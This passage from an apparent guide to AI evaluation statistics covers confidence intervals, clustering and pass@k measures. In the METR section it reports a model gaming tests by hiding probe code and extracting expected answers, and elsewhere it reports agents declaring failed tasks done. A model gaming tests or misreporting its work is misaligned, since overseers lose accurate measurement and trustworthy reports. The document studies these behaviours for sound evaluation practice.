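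Here, choosing a checkpoint on separate tests gained 1.3 points over keeping the last one, while Chang and colleagues found almost no gain. This may be because the agents here changed the training data between rounds, so their checkpoints differed more. Later rounds also often undid earlier progress. In 24 of 45 combinations of agent, base model and field, the last checkpoint scored below the one that did best on the practice tests.

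The safest procedure is to choose the checkpoint using separate tasks, fix that choice, and then run the reported trials. A developer who trained models from eight seeds and released the best one should publish the scores of all eight.

### Rules to fix before the first trial

A tester who doesn't fix the number of trials in advance can stop when the results look good. A model with a 30% chance of success on each trial has about a 5% chance of succeeding in more than half of ten trials. If the tester can stop after any trial up to the tenth, the chance that the model will have succeeded in more than half of the trials so far at some point is 41%.

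*AQLoRA* shows that an early result can disappear after one more run. After three training runs of each of two methods, one method's scores seemed much less repeatable than the other's, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03, below the conventional threshold of 0.05). A fourth run of each method raised the p-value to 0.60.

The plan can still allow for extra trials. For example, it might call for ten trials, then 20 more if three to seven of the first ten succeed. If the extra trials are run, the report must count all 30 and state the rule, because ordinary confidence intervals assume that the results did not influence the number of trials.

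Each trial also needs a full reset. The tester has to restore the files, databases and accounts, clear the agent's memory, and remove any trace of earlier attempts, such as the change history that Claude read in Anthropic's tests. Each trial also needs its own copy of any shared server or email account the work involves. It is useful to compare the early trials with the late ones, because a rising success rate may mean that something is carrying over.

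Some trials end without an ordinary success or failure. The following rules suit most tests of whether a model can do a job for a user.

| What happened | Usual rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| The system crashed | Run the trial again if the testing equipment failed | Count a failure if the model's own commands broke a stated limit |
| Time ran out | Count a failure | Run the trial again if the testing servers stalled |
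| The model refused | Count a failure | Report refusals separately if the question is what the model is able to do |
| The answer was in the wrong format | Count a failure if the job requires the format | Have a person score the content if only the content matters |
| The model cheated | Count a failure | Show other treatments beside the main result |

The model itself may have caused a crash, as with the memory spikes in Anthropic's container tests. Dropping all crashed trials would therefore favour an agent that often uses more memory than the task allows. Whoever decides what caused a crash should read the logs without knowing whether the trial was going well.

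The report should give the number of trials in each row and show how much the exclusions could change the success rate. If a model succeeds in three of ten trials and the tester excludes two others, the success rate is three out of eight, or 37.5%. Counting the two excluded trials as failures gives 30%, and counting them as successes gives 50%.

How a study treats answers that break the required format can change its conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked their models to end every answer with a specific line. In mathematics, their released Greek model scored 83.3%, while the original model they fine-tuned scored 92.9%. The Greek model left out the line in 18.2% of its answers, and the original did so in 3.3%. Among answers that included the line, the Greek model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%.

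The 9.6-point gap matters to a company whose software reads that final line. A researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning damaged the model's mathematics would learn more from the second pair of scores, but that comparison is imperfect too, because the models left out the line on different questions, which may have been harder than the rest.

Human trials also need rules about which ones count. METR (2026) explains that it left out failed human attempts when it estimated how long tasks take, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Its estimates would have been longer if it had treated a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that. A tester who excludes unlucky human attempts but counts every unlucky model trial as a failure makes the model look worse than it is.

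### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, that was meant to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

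| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none reported |

Leaving out the trials with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Leaving them out can also bias the result. If a model cheats mainly when it can't solve a task, dropping those trials removes many of its likely failures.

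Counting cheating as failure has a drawback too, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The 11.3 hours may therefore understate its ability. Even so, this rule is the best way to measure how often a model does the work it was given. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can satisfy the scorer, which is of little use to someone who needs a working program.

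In a small test, the way the tester counts cheating can decide whether the model succeeds in a minority or a majority of trials. Suppose that a model passes the automatic scoring in six of ten trials, and the tester then finds that it cheated in three of those six. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester drops those three trials, and 60% if cheating counts as success.

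METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate. All of these ways of handling cheating depend on detecting it. When a test has only a few successes, a person can read the full record of each one before counting it.

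## Computing the success rate and its uncertainty

The fine-tuned model in the first example reached the expert standard in three of ten trials, a success rate of 30%. This is an estimate of the model's true rate, the share of trials in which it would meet that standard if the tester could repeat the same task without limit. Even a model with a true rate of 30% gets exactly three successes in ten only about 27% of the time, so the report needs to give a range beside the 30%.

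### Three successes in ten trials

The textbook method starts from the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over many repetitions of the test. For a success rate p from n trials, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With three successes in ten trials, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the 30% success rate gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 58%. The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell-shaped curve. Ten results are too few for the approximation to be accurate. If the true rate is 30% and the tester repeats the ten-trial test many times, only 84% of the intervals will contain it.

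Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two replacements for small tests, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem.) The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error worked out from the true rate and not from the observed one. For s successes in n trials, with z = 1.96:

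centre = (s + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

half-width = z × √(s × (n − s) ÷ n + z²/4) ÷ (n + z²)

For three successes in ten trials, the centre is 4.92 ÷ 13.84, or 35.6%, and the half-width is 24.8 points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The centre is above 30% because the formula in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the count.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit, about 7%, is the success rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of three or more successes. Its upper limit, about 65%, is the rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

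A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each possible success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) after s successes and f failures is the standard distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). Here that is Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of 33% and a middle 95% from about 11% to 61%.

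| Method | 95% interval for 3 in 10 | How often such intervals contain a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 2% to 58% | 84% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7% to 65% | 99% |

All four intervals include 50%, so three successes in ten do not establish that the model fails more often than it succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time will get three or fewer in ten about 17% of the time. Given the uniform prior, the Beta(4, 8) curve implies about an 11% chance that the true rate exceeds 50%. The tester can say that the model succeeded in a minority of these ten trials and that it probably succeeds less than half the time overall, but the second claim needs more evidence.

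### How many trials are enough

Nine successes in 30 trials also give a success rate of 30%, but the exact 95% interval is now about 15% to 49%. That is just enough to show that the model succeeds less than half the time. One more success would have brought 50% back inside the interval.

The next table shows the largest number of successes for which the exact interval lies wholly below 50%. The last column gives the chance of such a result for a model whose true success rate is 30%.

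| Trials | Most successes allowed | Chance of that few at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15% |
| 20 | 5 | 42% |
| 30 | 9 | 59% |
| 50 | 17 | 78% |
| 100 | 39 | 98% |

A tester who plans 30 trials therefore has a fair chance of an inconclusive result even if the model's true success rate is well below one half. Fifty trials are a more sensible minimum where feasible, and the tester needs many more if the true rate is closer to one half. With a true rate of 40%, even 100 trials would give a conclusive result less than half the time, and the tester would need about 200 for an 80% chance of one.

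If "failures" replaces "successes", the same table works for claims that a model succeeds more than half the time. In ten trials, only nine or ten successes would show that the model usually reaches the standard.

Sometimes the tester wants a precise estimate of the success rate, not just whether it is above or below one half. The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving the width takes four times as many trials. Estimating a rate near 30% to within five percentage points either way takes about 320 trials.

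### When no trial succeeds

If a model fails all ten trials, the formula from the central limit theorem gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from 0% to 0%. This is wrong, since ten failures don't prove that success is impossible.

The useful figure here is an upper bound, the highest true rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible. If a model has a true rate p, the chance that it fails n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% bound:

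upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When none of more than about 30 trials succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer as the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate. This bound is one-sided because the lower limit is already known to be zero. The two-sided exact 95% interval for zero successes in ten trials is wider and reaches 31%, so the report should state which kind it gives.

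Uncertainty about the success rate matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. A model with a true rate of 26% has a 5% chance of failing all ten of the tester's trials. Somebody who then made ten more attempts with it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester can correctly report that the model failed in all ten trials, but not that it cannot do the task. By the same calculation, a model that succeeds in all ten trials may have a true rate as low as 74%.

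### Estimating rates too low to observe

Showing that a success rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a success, which may be impractical when each trial lasts hours. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate very low success rates with fewer complete trials.

One method is to divide the task into *milestones* that the agent must pass in order, run many trials of each milestone from a state in which the earlier ones are already complete, and multiply the success rates. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task 0.25% of the time. The agent would then have about a 78% chance of failing all of a hundred complete trials. Running a hundred trials of each milestone takes no more work than running a hundred complete trials, and the product of the two success rates has a variance (the square of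 the standard error) about 9.5 times smaller than the success rate measured from complete trials.

The other method, *expert best-of-N*, is for milestones that the agent never passes. At each step the model proposes several actions, and a human expert reads them in order from most to least probable according to the model, choosing the first that seems likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert has to look, the lower the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone.

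Other researchers later checked both methods on ten short agent tasks, most of them with the model GPT-4o. They compared the estimates with the success rate from 100 full runs of each task. The milestone estimates were generally close when a trial counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the right order. When the researchers scored only the final answer, the estimates were much too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the confidence interval missed the actual rate. This happened because many tasks have several solutions, some of which skip the chosen milestones. The starting state also affected the results. On one task with an actual rate of 1%, starting the second milestone from a human-written solution instead of the agent's own work raised the estimate to 4.3%.

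Expert best-of-N did worse, and its estimates were almost unrelated to the actual rates. It estimated a 5% success rate on a debugging task where the agent had succeeded in 30% of its trials. This is partly because the scoring formula at least halves the estimate at every step, even when the agent's most probable action is the right one. Ten trivial steps would therefore reduce the estimate to less than a thousandth of its value.

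These were small tasks with older models, but the faults come from the methods themselves. Milestones are reasonable when there is only one route through the task. Otherwise they tend to underestimate the success rate, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. A tester who can't use milestones safely should report the upper bound from the complete trials, even if it is higher than hoped.

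### Comparing two models on the same task

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts in April 2026. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Ten attempts can establish little about which of two models is better. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, which measures how far the attempts went but can't be converted into a chance of finishing.

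In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed the network in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

| Model | Completed attempts | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
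| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts, and the earlier April checkpoint in three of ten. Fisher's exact test assumes that both have the same true success rate, so the nine successes are spread at random over the 20 attempts. The April checkpoint would then get three or fewer of them about 18.5% of the time. A gap at least this large in the other direction is equally likely, so the p-value is about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten attempts each, three successes against eight would still not be significant (p = 0.07), but three against nine would be (p = 0.02).

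A Bayesian comparison favours the newer checkpoint more strongly. With a uniform prior on each checkpoint's success rate, there is about a 90% chance that the newer one's true rate is higher, though testers usually ask for 95%. This result differs from that of Fisher's test partly because the two methods answer different questions and partly because Fisher's test is conservative with small samples. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which assume that one model almost always succeeds and the other almost always fails.

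An interval for the difference is more informative than either figure. One method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts the newer checkpoint between 12 percentage points worse and 60 points better, so the counts are consistent with a large improvement or none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, a tester would need roughly 40 attempts with each model. Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40% would take about 350 attempts with each.

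Equal counts are also inconclusive. GPT-5.5 and the April checkpoint each succeeded three times, but by the same method their true rates could differ by as much as 36 points in either direction.

The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation before, so this is further evidence of improvement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* draws mainly on a separate set of narrower tasks, where it tracks the length of task that models can complete. AISI's view that cyber capability is advancing quickly therefore doesn't rest on these counts.

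### When the trials come from many tasks

The trials so far have all been attempts at the same task, but most tests use many tasks. Ten trials of one task provide less information about the overall success rate than one trial of each of ten tasks, because trials of the same task share whatever makes it easy or hard. Statisticians call such groups of related results *clusters*.

Models A and B from the second example both succeeded in 300 of 1,000 trials. Model A had the same chance of success on all 100 tasks, while model B always solved 30 of them and never solved the other 70. If a tester treats the 1,000 trials as independent, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for both models.

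That is correct for Model A. For Model B it is far too small if the tester wants to know how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind. Running a task ten times told the tester nothing about Model B that one trial would not have shown, so there are really only 100 results. The right calculation uses one average per task:

standard error = √(sum of (task average − overall average)² ÷ (T × (T − 1)))

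where T is the number of tasks. It gives about 1.4 points for Model A and 4.6 for Model B. The 95% intervals are about 27% to 33% for A and 21% to 39% for B.

The *design effect*, a standard measure of how much clustering inflates the variance, gives the same answer. With m trials per task, it is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two trials of the same task. For Model A, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. For Model B, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 10, so its 1,000 trials give the same precision as 100 independent trials.

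Real tests can show similar gaps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on tests with related questions. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

#### The task-level bootstrap

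A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results the tester already has. For Models A and B it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats. Whenever a task comes up, take all ten of its trials together.
2. Compute the success rate for this new sample.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

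For Model B this gives roughly 21% to 39%, as the formula does. A tester who draws single trials instead of whole tasks will again get the 1.4-point standard error, which is too small. Miller thinks a bootstrap is unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for statistics such as pass@k that have no easy formula. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, computes clustered errors and bootstraps from tables of evaluation results.

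Tasks can also be related to one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. When problems share templates, the bootstrap has to draw whole templates, and there have to be enough of them. With ten templates, Qiu's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. In a similar test on software repair tasks, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two code repositories and never when they came from one, since a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

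#### More trials or more tasks

Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and a part that comes from luck within each task. Extra trials of the same tasks reduce only the second part. If the tester ran 100 trials per task instead of ten, Model A's standard error would fall from 1.4 points to about 0.5, but Model B's would stay at 4.6.

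Most models are somewhere between the two. Miller considers a case where success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Going from one trial per task to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. In that case, 1,000 tasks with one trial each would give half the standard error of 100 tasks with ten trials each. A tester who only wants an overall score should therefore add tasks before adding trials. But Models A and B would look the same with one trial per task, so measuring consistency also requires repeated trials.

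Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the uncertainty. Miller shows that on true-or-false questions it can turn a model like the evenly spread one into a model like B, which gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance within each question but triples the variance between questions.

The ten runs of DeepSWE-preview by Bjarnason and colleagues illustrate both parts. In its better agent program, the model averaged 34.4%, and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ten-run average therefore has a standard error of about half a point as a measure of performance on those 500 tasks. As an estimate for new tasks of the same kind, it has a standard error of about 1.6 points by Miller's division. Bjarnason and colleagues' advice on how many runs it takes to detect a small improvement concerns the fixed 500 tasks, so a gain detected this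 way might not carry over to other tasks.

When two models attempt the same tasks, the tester should compute the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both models, so part of the variation cancels. In an example of Miller's, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, using these differences reduces the variance of the comparison by a third. Detecting a three-point difference with 80% probability still takes about 970 tasks, assuming similar conditions and no random variation between trials of the same task. With 198 tasks, the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect is 13.2 points with one trial per task and 7.5 points with ten.

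### The dispute over methods

Miller recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem for evaluations in general, with the adjustments for clusters and pairs. Bowyer and colleagues object that many current tests are too small for this method. A specialised test may have only a few dozen tasks, because expert tasks are expensive to write. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%.

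The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. But the Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well, and when they changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally remained at least as good as those from the central limit theorem. Since the better methods take one line of code, there is little reason to use the central limit theorem on a small test. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands of questions, and deliberately give no exact threshold for when it becomes safe.

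Miller is right that the tester has to count the right things, however good the interval formula is. A Wilson interval for Model B's 300 successes in 1,000 trials runs from 27% to 33%, and for new tasks it is just as wrong as the textbook interval. For a small number of clusters, Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian model that estimates the spread between clusters along with the overall rate. It was the only method they tried that gave correct intervals in that case, though again the test data were generated from the model's own assumptions.

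*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives each question its own uniform prior, updates it with that question's trials, and averages the results. The method has exact formulas, so it needs no simulation, and it handles graded marks, such as "acceptable with minor changes", as easily as plain success and failure. For a single task it gives the same Beta(4, 8) as before.

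When a test has several tasks, the uncertainty this method reports applies to those tasks, not new ones. This is appropriate when the test contains all the work that matters, such as a fixed list of safety checks. The method can also show when there are too few trials to rank models. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models whose true averages were 60.8% and 62.1%, Hariri and colleagues needed about 199 trials per question to rank the models correctly with 95% confidence.

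The uniform priors cause a problem when the tester wants the success rate and not just a ranking. With ten trials per task, the method turns an average of 30% into (10 × 0.30 + 1) ÷ 12, or 33.3%. For Models A and B, the 95% ranges are roughly 31% to 36% and 32% to 35%, and both exclude the true 30%. A uniform prior is a mild assumption for one task, but 100 of them together amount to a strong assumption that the average is near 50%. The same formula applies to every model with the same number of trials, so rankings don't change. Hariri and colleagues also show how to convert their uncertainty estimate into one for the plain average, and a report on success rates should use that version.

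They suggest that results from an older model, or from the base model of a fine-tuned one, could serve as the prior and save trials. In their simulations this helped at first, but giving the old results too much weight made the rankings worse. Using such a prior would be especially risky for the fine-tuned model with three successes in ten trials. If its base model had failed all ten of its trials and the tester used those as the prior, the chance that the fine-tuned model's true rate exceeds one half would fall from 11% to less than 0.1%. Most of that confidence would come from the base model's results, even though the developer fine-tuned the model to change its success rate.

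The choice of method therefore depends mainly on how many tasks there are and which tasks the claim is about.

| Results | Claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials of one task | About that task | Wilson or Bayesian interval; the exact interval if 95% must be guaranteed |
| No successes on one task | About that task | One-sided upper bound |
| Hundreds of tasks | About new tasks of the same kind | Standard error from task averages, or task-level bootstrap |
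| A few tasks | About new tasks of the same kind | Results for each task, with a Bayesian clustered model if an overall figure is needed |
| Several trials on each of a fixed set of tasks | About those tasks only | Plain average, with the converted uncertainty from Hariri and colleagues |

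## Showing how success is spread over tasks and trials

Two models can have the same overall success rate of 30% even if Model A may fail at any task and Model B completes each task either every time or never. To tell them apart, the tester has to calculate results for each task separately, usually pass@k (at least one success in k trials) and pass^k (success in all k trials).

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

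If a model's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that k trials all fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is p^k. In practice, the tester knows only that c of n trials succeeded. Putting c ÷ n in place of p gives a *plug-in* estimate, which is biased.

If the true success rate on a task is 30%, the true pass@5 is 83% and the true pass^5 is 0.24%. Plug-in estimates from ten trials would average 76% for pass@5 and 1.1% for pass^5 over many repeats of the test. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove these errors, because each estimate is off in the same direction on every task.

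An unbiased estimate comes from imagining that the tester had run only k trials, and picking those k at random from the n on record. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of the C(n, k) possible sets of trials, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) credits the first formula to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on language models trained on code. It credits the second to Yao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

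The fine-tuned model that succeeded in three of ten trials is a simple example. Of the 252 ways to pick five of its trials, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21 ÷ 252, or 92%. Of the 45 ways to pick two trials, three contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3 ÷ 45, or 7%.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53% | 7% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

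"Unbiased" means that the estimates are right on average over many tests, not that each one is accurate. The model failed only seven times, so any eight of its recorded trials must include a success, and the formula gives a pass@8 of 100%, even though eight new trials could all fail. Putting the two ends of the Wilson interval, 11% and 60%, into the basic formula gives a pass@5 of 43% to 99%.

Neither formula works when k is larger than n. A tester who has run ten trials and wants pass@100 must run more trials or make an assumption about p. Ten failures don't justify assuming that p is zero, because a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred trials.

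### What the figures show for models A and B

When a test has many tasks, the tester computes both figures for each task first and then averages them. The true values for the two models are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@2 | 51% | 30% |
| pass^2 | 9% | 30% |
| pass@10 | 97% | 30% |
| pass^10 | 0.0006% | 30% |

Skipping the first step and applying the formulas to the overall success rate gives Model A's column for both models. This assumes that every task is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true.

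A buyer of Model B should find out which tasks it completes, give it those, and send the rest to people. Running it again on a task it has failed wastes money. Before relying on the model for a new task, the buyer should run one trial and check the result carefully, which is enough to show whether the model can do it.

With Model A, there is no safe group of tasks to hand over. Somebody has to check every result, including results on tasks that went well last week. If checking is cheap and a failed attempt does no harm, running the model until it succeeds takes 3.3 trials on average. (The section on matching the claim to the success rate covers when such retries are legitimate.)

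Model B can't do 70 of the tasks, so its developers need to give it new abilities, perhaps through better training data or tools. Model A can already do all 100, though not consistently, so its developers need to make it more reliable. A safety assessor should usually worry more about A, since an attacker with ten attempts at each task would complete about 97 of the 100 with A and only 30 with B.

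### Business tasks with 20 trials each

Li and colleagues at Microsoft and four American universities have published an unusually detailed test of this kind. Their software, Thinkingbox, gives an agent the tools and records of an invented company and has it handle requests from customers or employees. The 507 tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and at a consulting firm. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer or employee and reveals some facts only if the agent asks.

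When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the one correct result. The trial fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. On 30 of the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also checks the agent's final message.

In one failed trial, a bank employee with read-only access to an application asked for permission to make changes. The agent confirmed his role and tried to grant the access directly. The tool returned an error because he already had some access. The bank's policy was to treat such an upgrade as a new access request, and the agent never recovered from the error.

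Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 trials per model. Each trial started from a fresh copy of the records. The table shows five of the models, and its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 | 160 |
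| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 45 | 128 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 54 | 38 | 415 |

Of the models in these results, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are the most like Models A and B. Their success rates differ by less than a percentage point, well within the uncertainty. But GPT-6 Astra gave the same result in all 20 trials on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 gave mixed results on four fifths of them. A company that wants to automate some of its requests could safely hand over far more of them to GPT-6 Astra, provided it knew which ones. Kimi-K3 would succeed at least once on more of the requests if each were tried repeatedly, so it would be more useful for finding out whether a request is possible at all.

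The ranking therefore depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra comes fifth of the 18 models on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 comes first on pass@20, sixth on pass@1 and well behind the leaders on pass^20. The 95% intervals for pass^20 are about 43% to 52% for Claude Opus 5 and 43% to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so the test doesn't show which is more dependable. Both are ahead of GPT-5.4, whose interval is 27% to 35%.

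The results for Claude Opus 5 also show how inaccurate it can be to estimate pass^20 and pass@20 from the overall average. Its average success rate of 66.5% would imply a pass^20 of about 0.03% and a pass@20 of almost exactly 100%, but the measured figures are 47.5% and 79.1%, respectively.

#### How to read the 20-trial figures

The published pass^20 figures need correcting before anyone compares them. With 20 trials and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is 1 for a task with 20 successes and 0 for any other. Li and colleagues preferred the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one can't distinguish between weak models that rarely or never succeed in all 20 trials of a task. With the plug-in estimate, a task with 19 successes still adds 0.36 of a task to the total.

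For Claude Opus 5, however, the published figure equals the share of tasks that it always solved, 241 of 507. Such a match would be very unlikely under the plug-in formula, so Li and colleagues may not have used the same method for every model. All the models can be compared consistently by the share of tasks they always solved, which is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 25.2% for GPT-5.4 and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. The order of these models stays the same, but the gap between the leaders and the others widens.

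"Always solved" means solved in all 20 trials. Such a task could have a true success rate as low as 86%, according to the previous section's upper-bound calculation applied to failures. A task that failed in all 20 trials could have a rate as high as 14%.

A rare fault can lower pass^20 much more than pass@1. Li and colleagues count technical errors as failures. In a sample of 9,157 conversations that they examined for another purpose, 63 (0.7%) ended in a technical error. If errors occurred at random at that rate, even a perfect agent would complete all 20 trials on only about 87% of tasks. That is far above any model's result, so technical errors explain little of the gap. They would matter a great deal if a developer wanted to show that a model succeeds every time.

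The 20 trials of a task also aren't exact repeats. The simulated user words its replies differently each time, so the figures measure how well an agent handles varied conversations as well as its own randomness. The simulated user also sometimes makes things up. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of its replies as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they checked. The share of replies flagged ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one model to 24% with another, so these errors may have affected some models' results more than others.

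A real business could rarely match the pass@20 figures, because each trial began with clean records. A company can't always undo a wrong refund and start again, and it may not know that it needs to. Among 79,853 failed trials by 12 models, 81% ended with the agent marking the work as done after making at least one change to the records. A manager who read only the final message would have mistaken many of these for successes. A business could match Kimi-K3's 93.9% only if somebody could recognise the correct result and reverse the others.

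An overall success rate can hide differences between fields as well as between tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57% of its trials overall, but in 82% of those on retail tasks and 41% of those on the bank's internal support.

#### What the test leaves open

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks of the same kind, which raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. They report only pass@1 for the fine-tuned model, so a reader can't tell whether it learned to complete new tasks or became more consistent on the 415 that the original model completed in only some trials. The second is more likely, because they left out training tasks that the original model almost always or almost never completed. They could have answered the question by reporting how many tasks each version always completed and how many it never completed.

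The tasks resemble those of a support desk more than those of a radiologist or a senior engineer, so they aren't expert-level work in the sense used here. Most take between four and nine actions on average, depending on the field, and the simulated user is always cooperative. Every task has a single correct result, so Li and colleagues left out cases with several defensible answers, which are common in professional work. Their rankings include only models, so they don't show how often a trained employee would get the same task right 20 times. The results are good evidence that models with similar averages can differ greatly in consistency, but a hospital can't use them to predict how consistent a fine-tuned model will be at reading scans.

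### Easy questions answered every time

Models also give inconsistent results on questions that need no expertise. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google released a test of 544 simple questions, which come in families of four close variants. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and its results for 18 models.

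| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Single answers that were right (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
| Families with at least one right answer (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Families with every answer right (family pass^4) | 80.5% to 92.4% |

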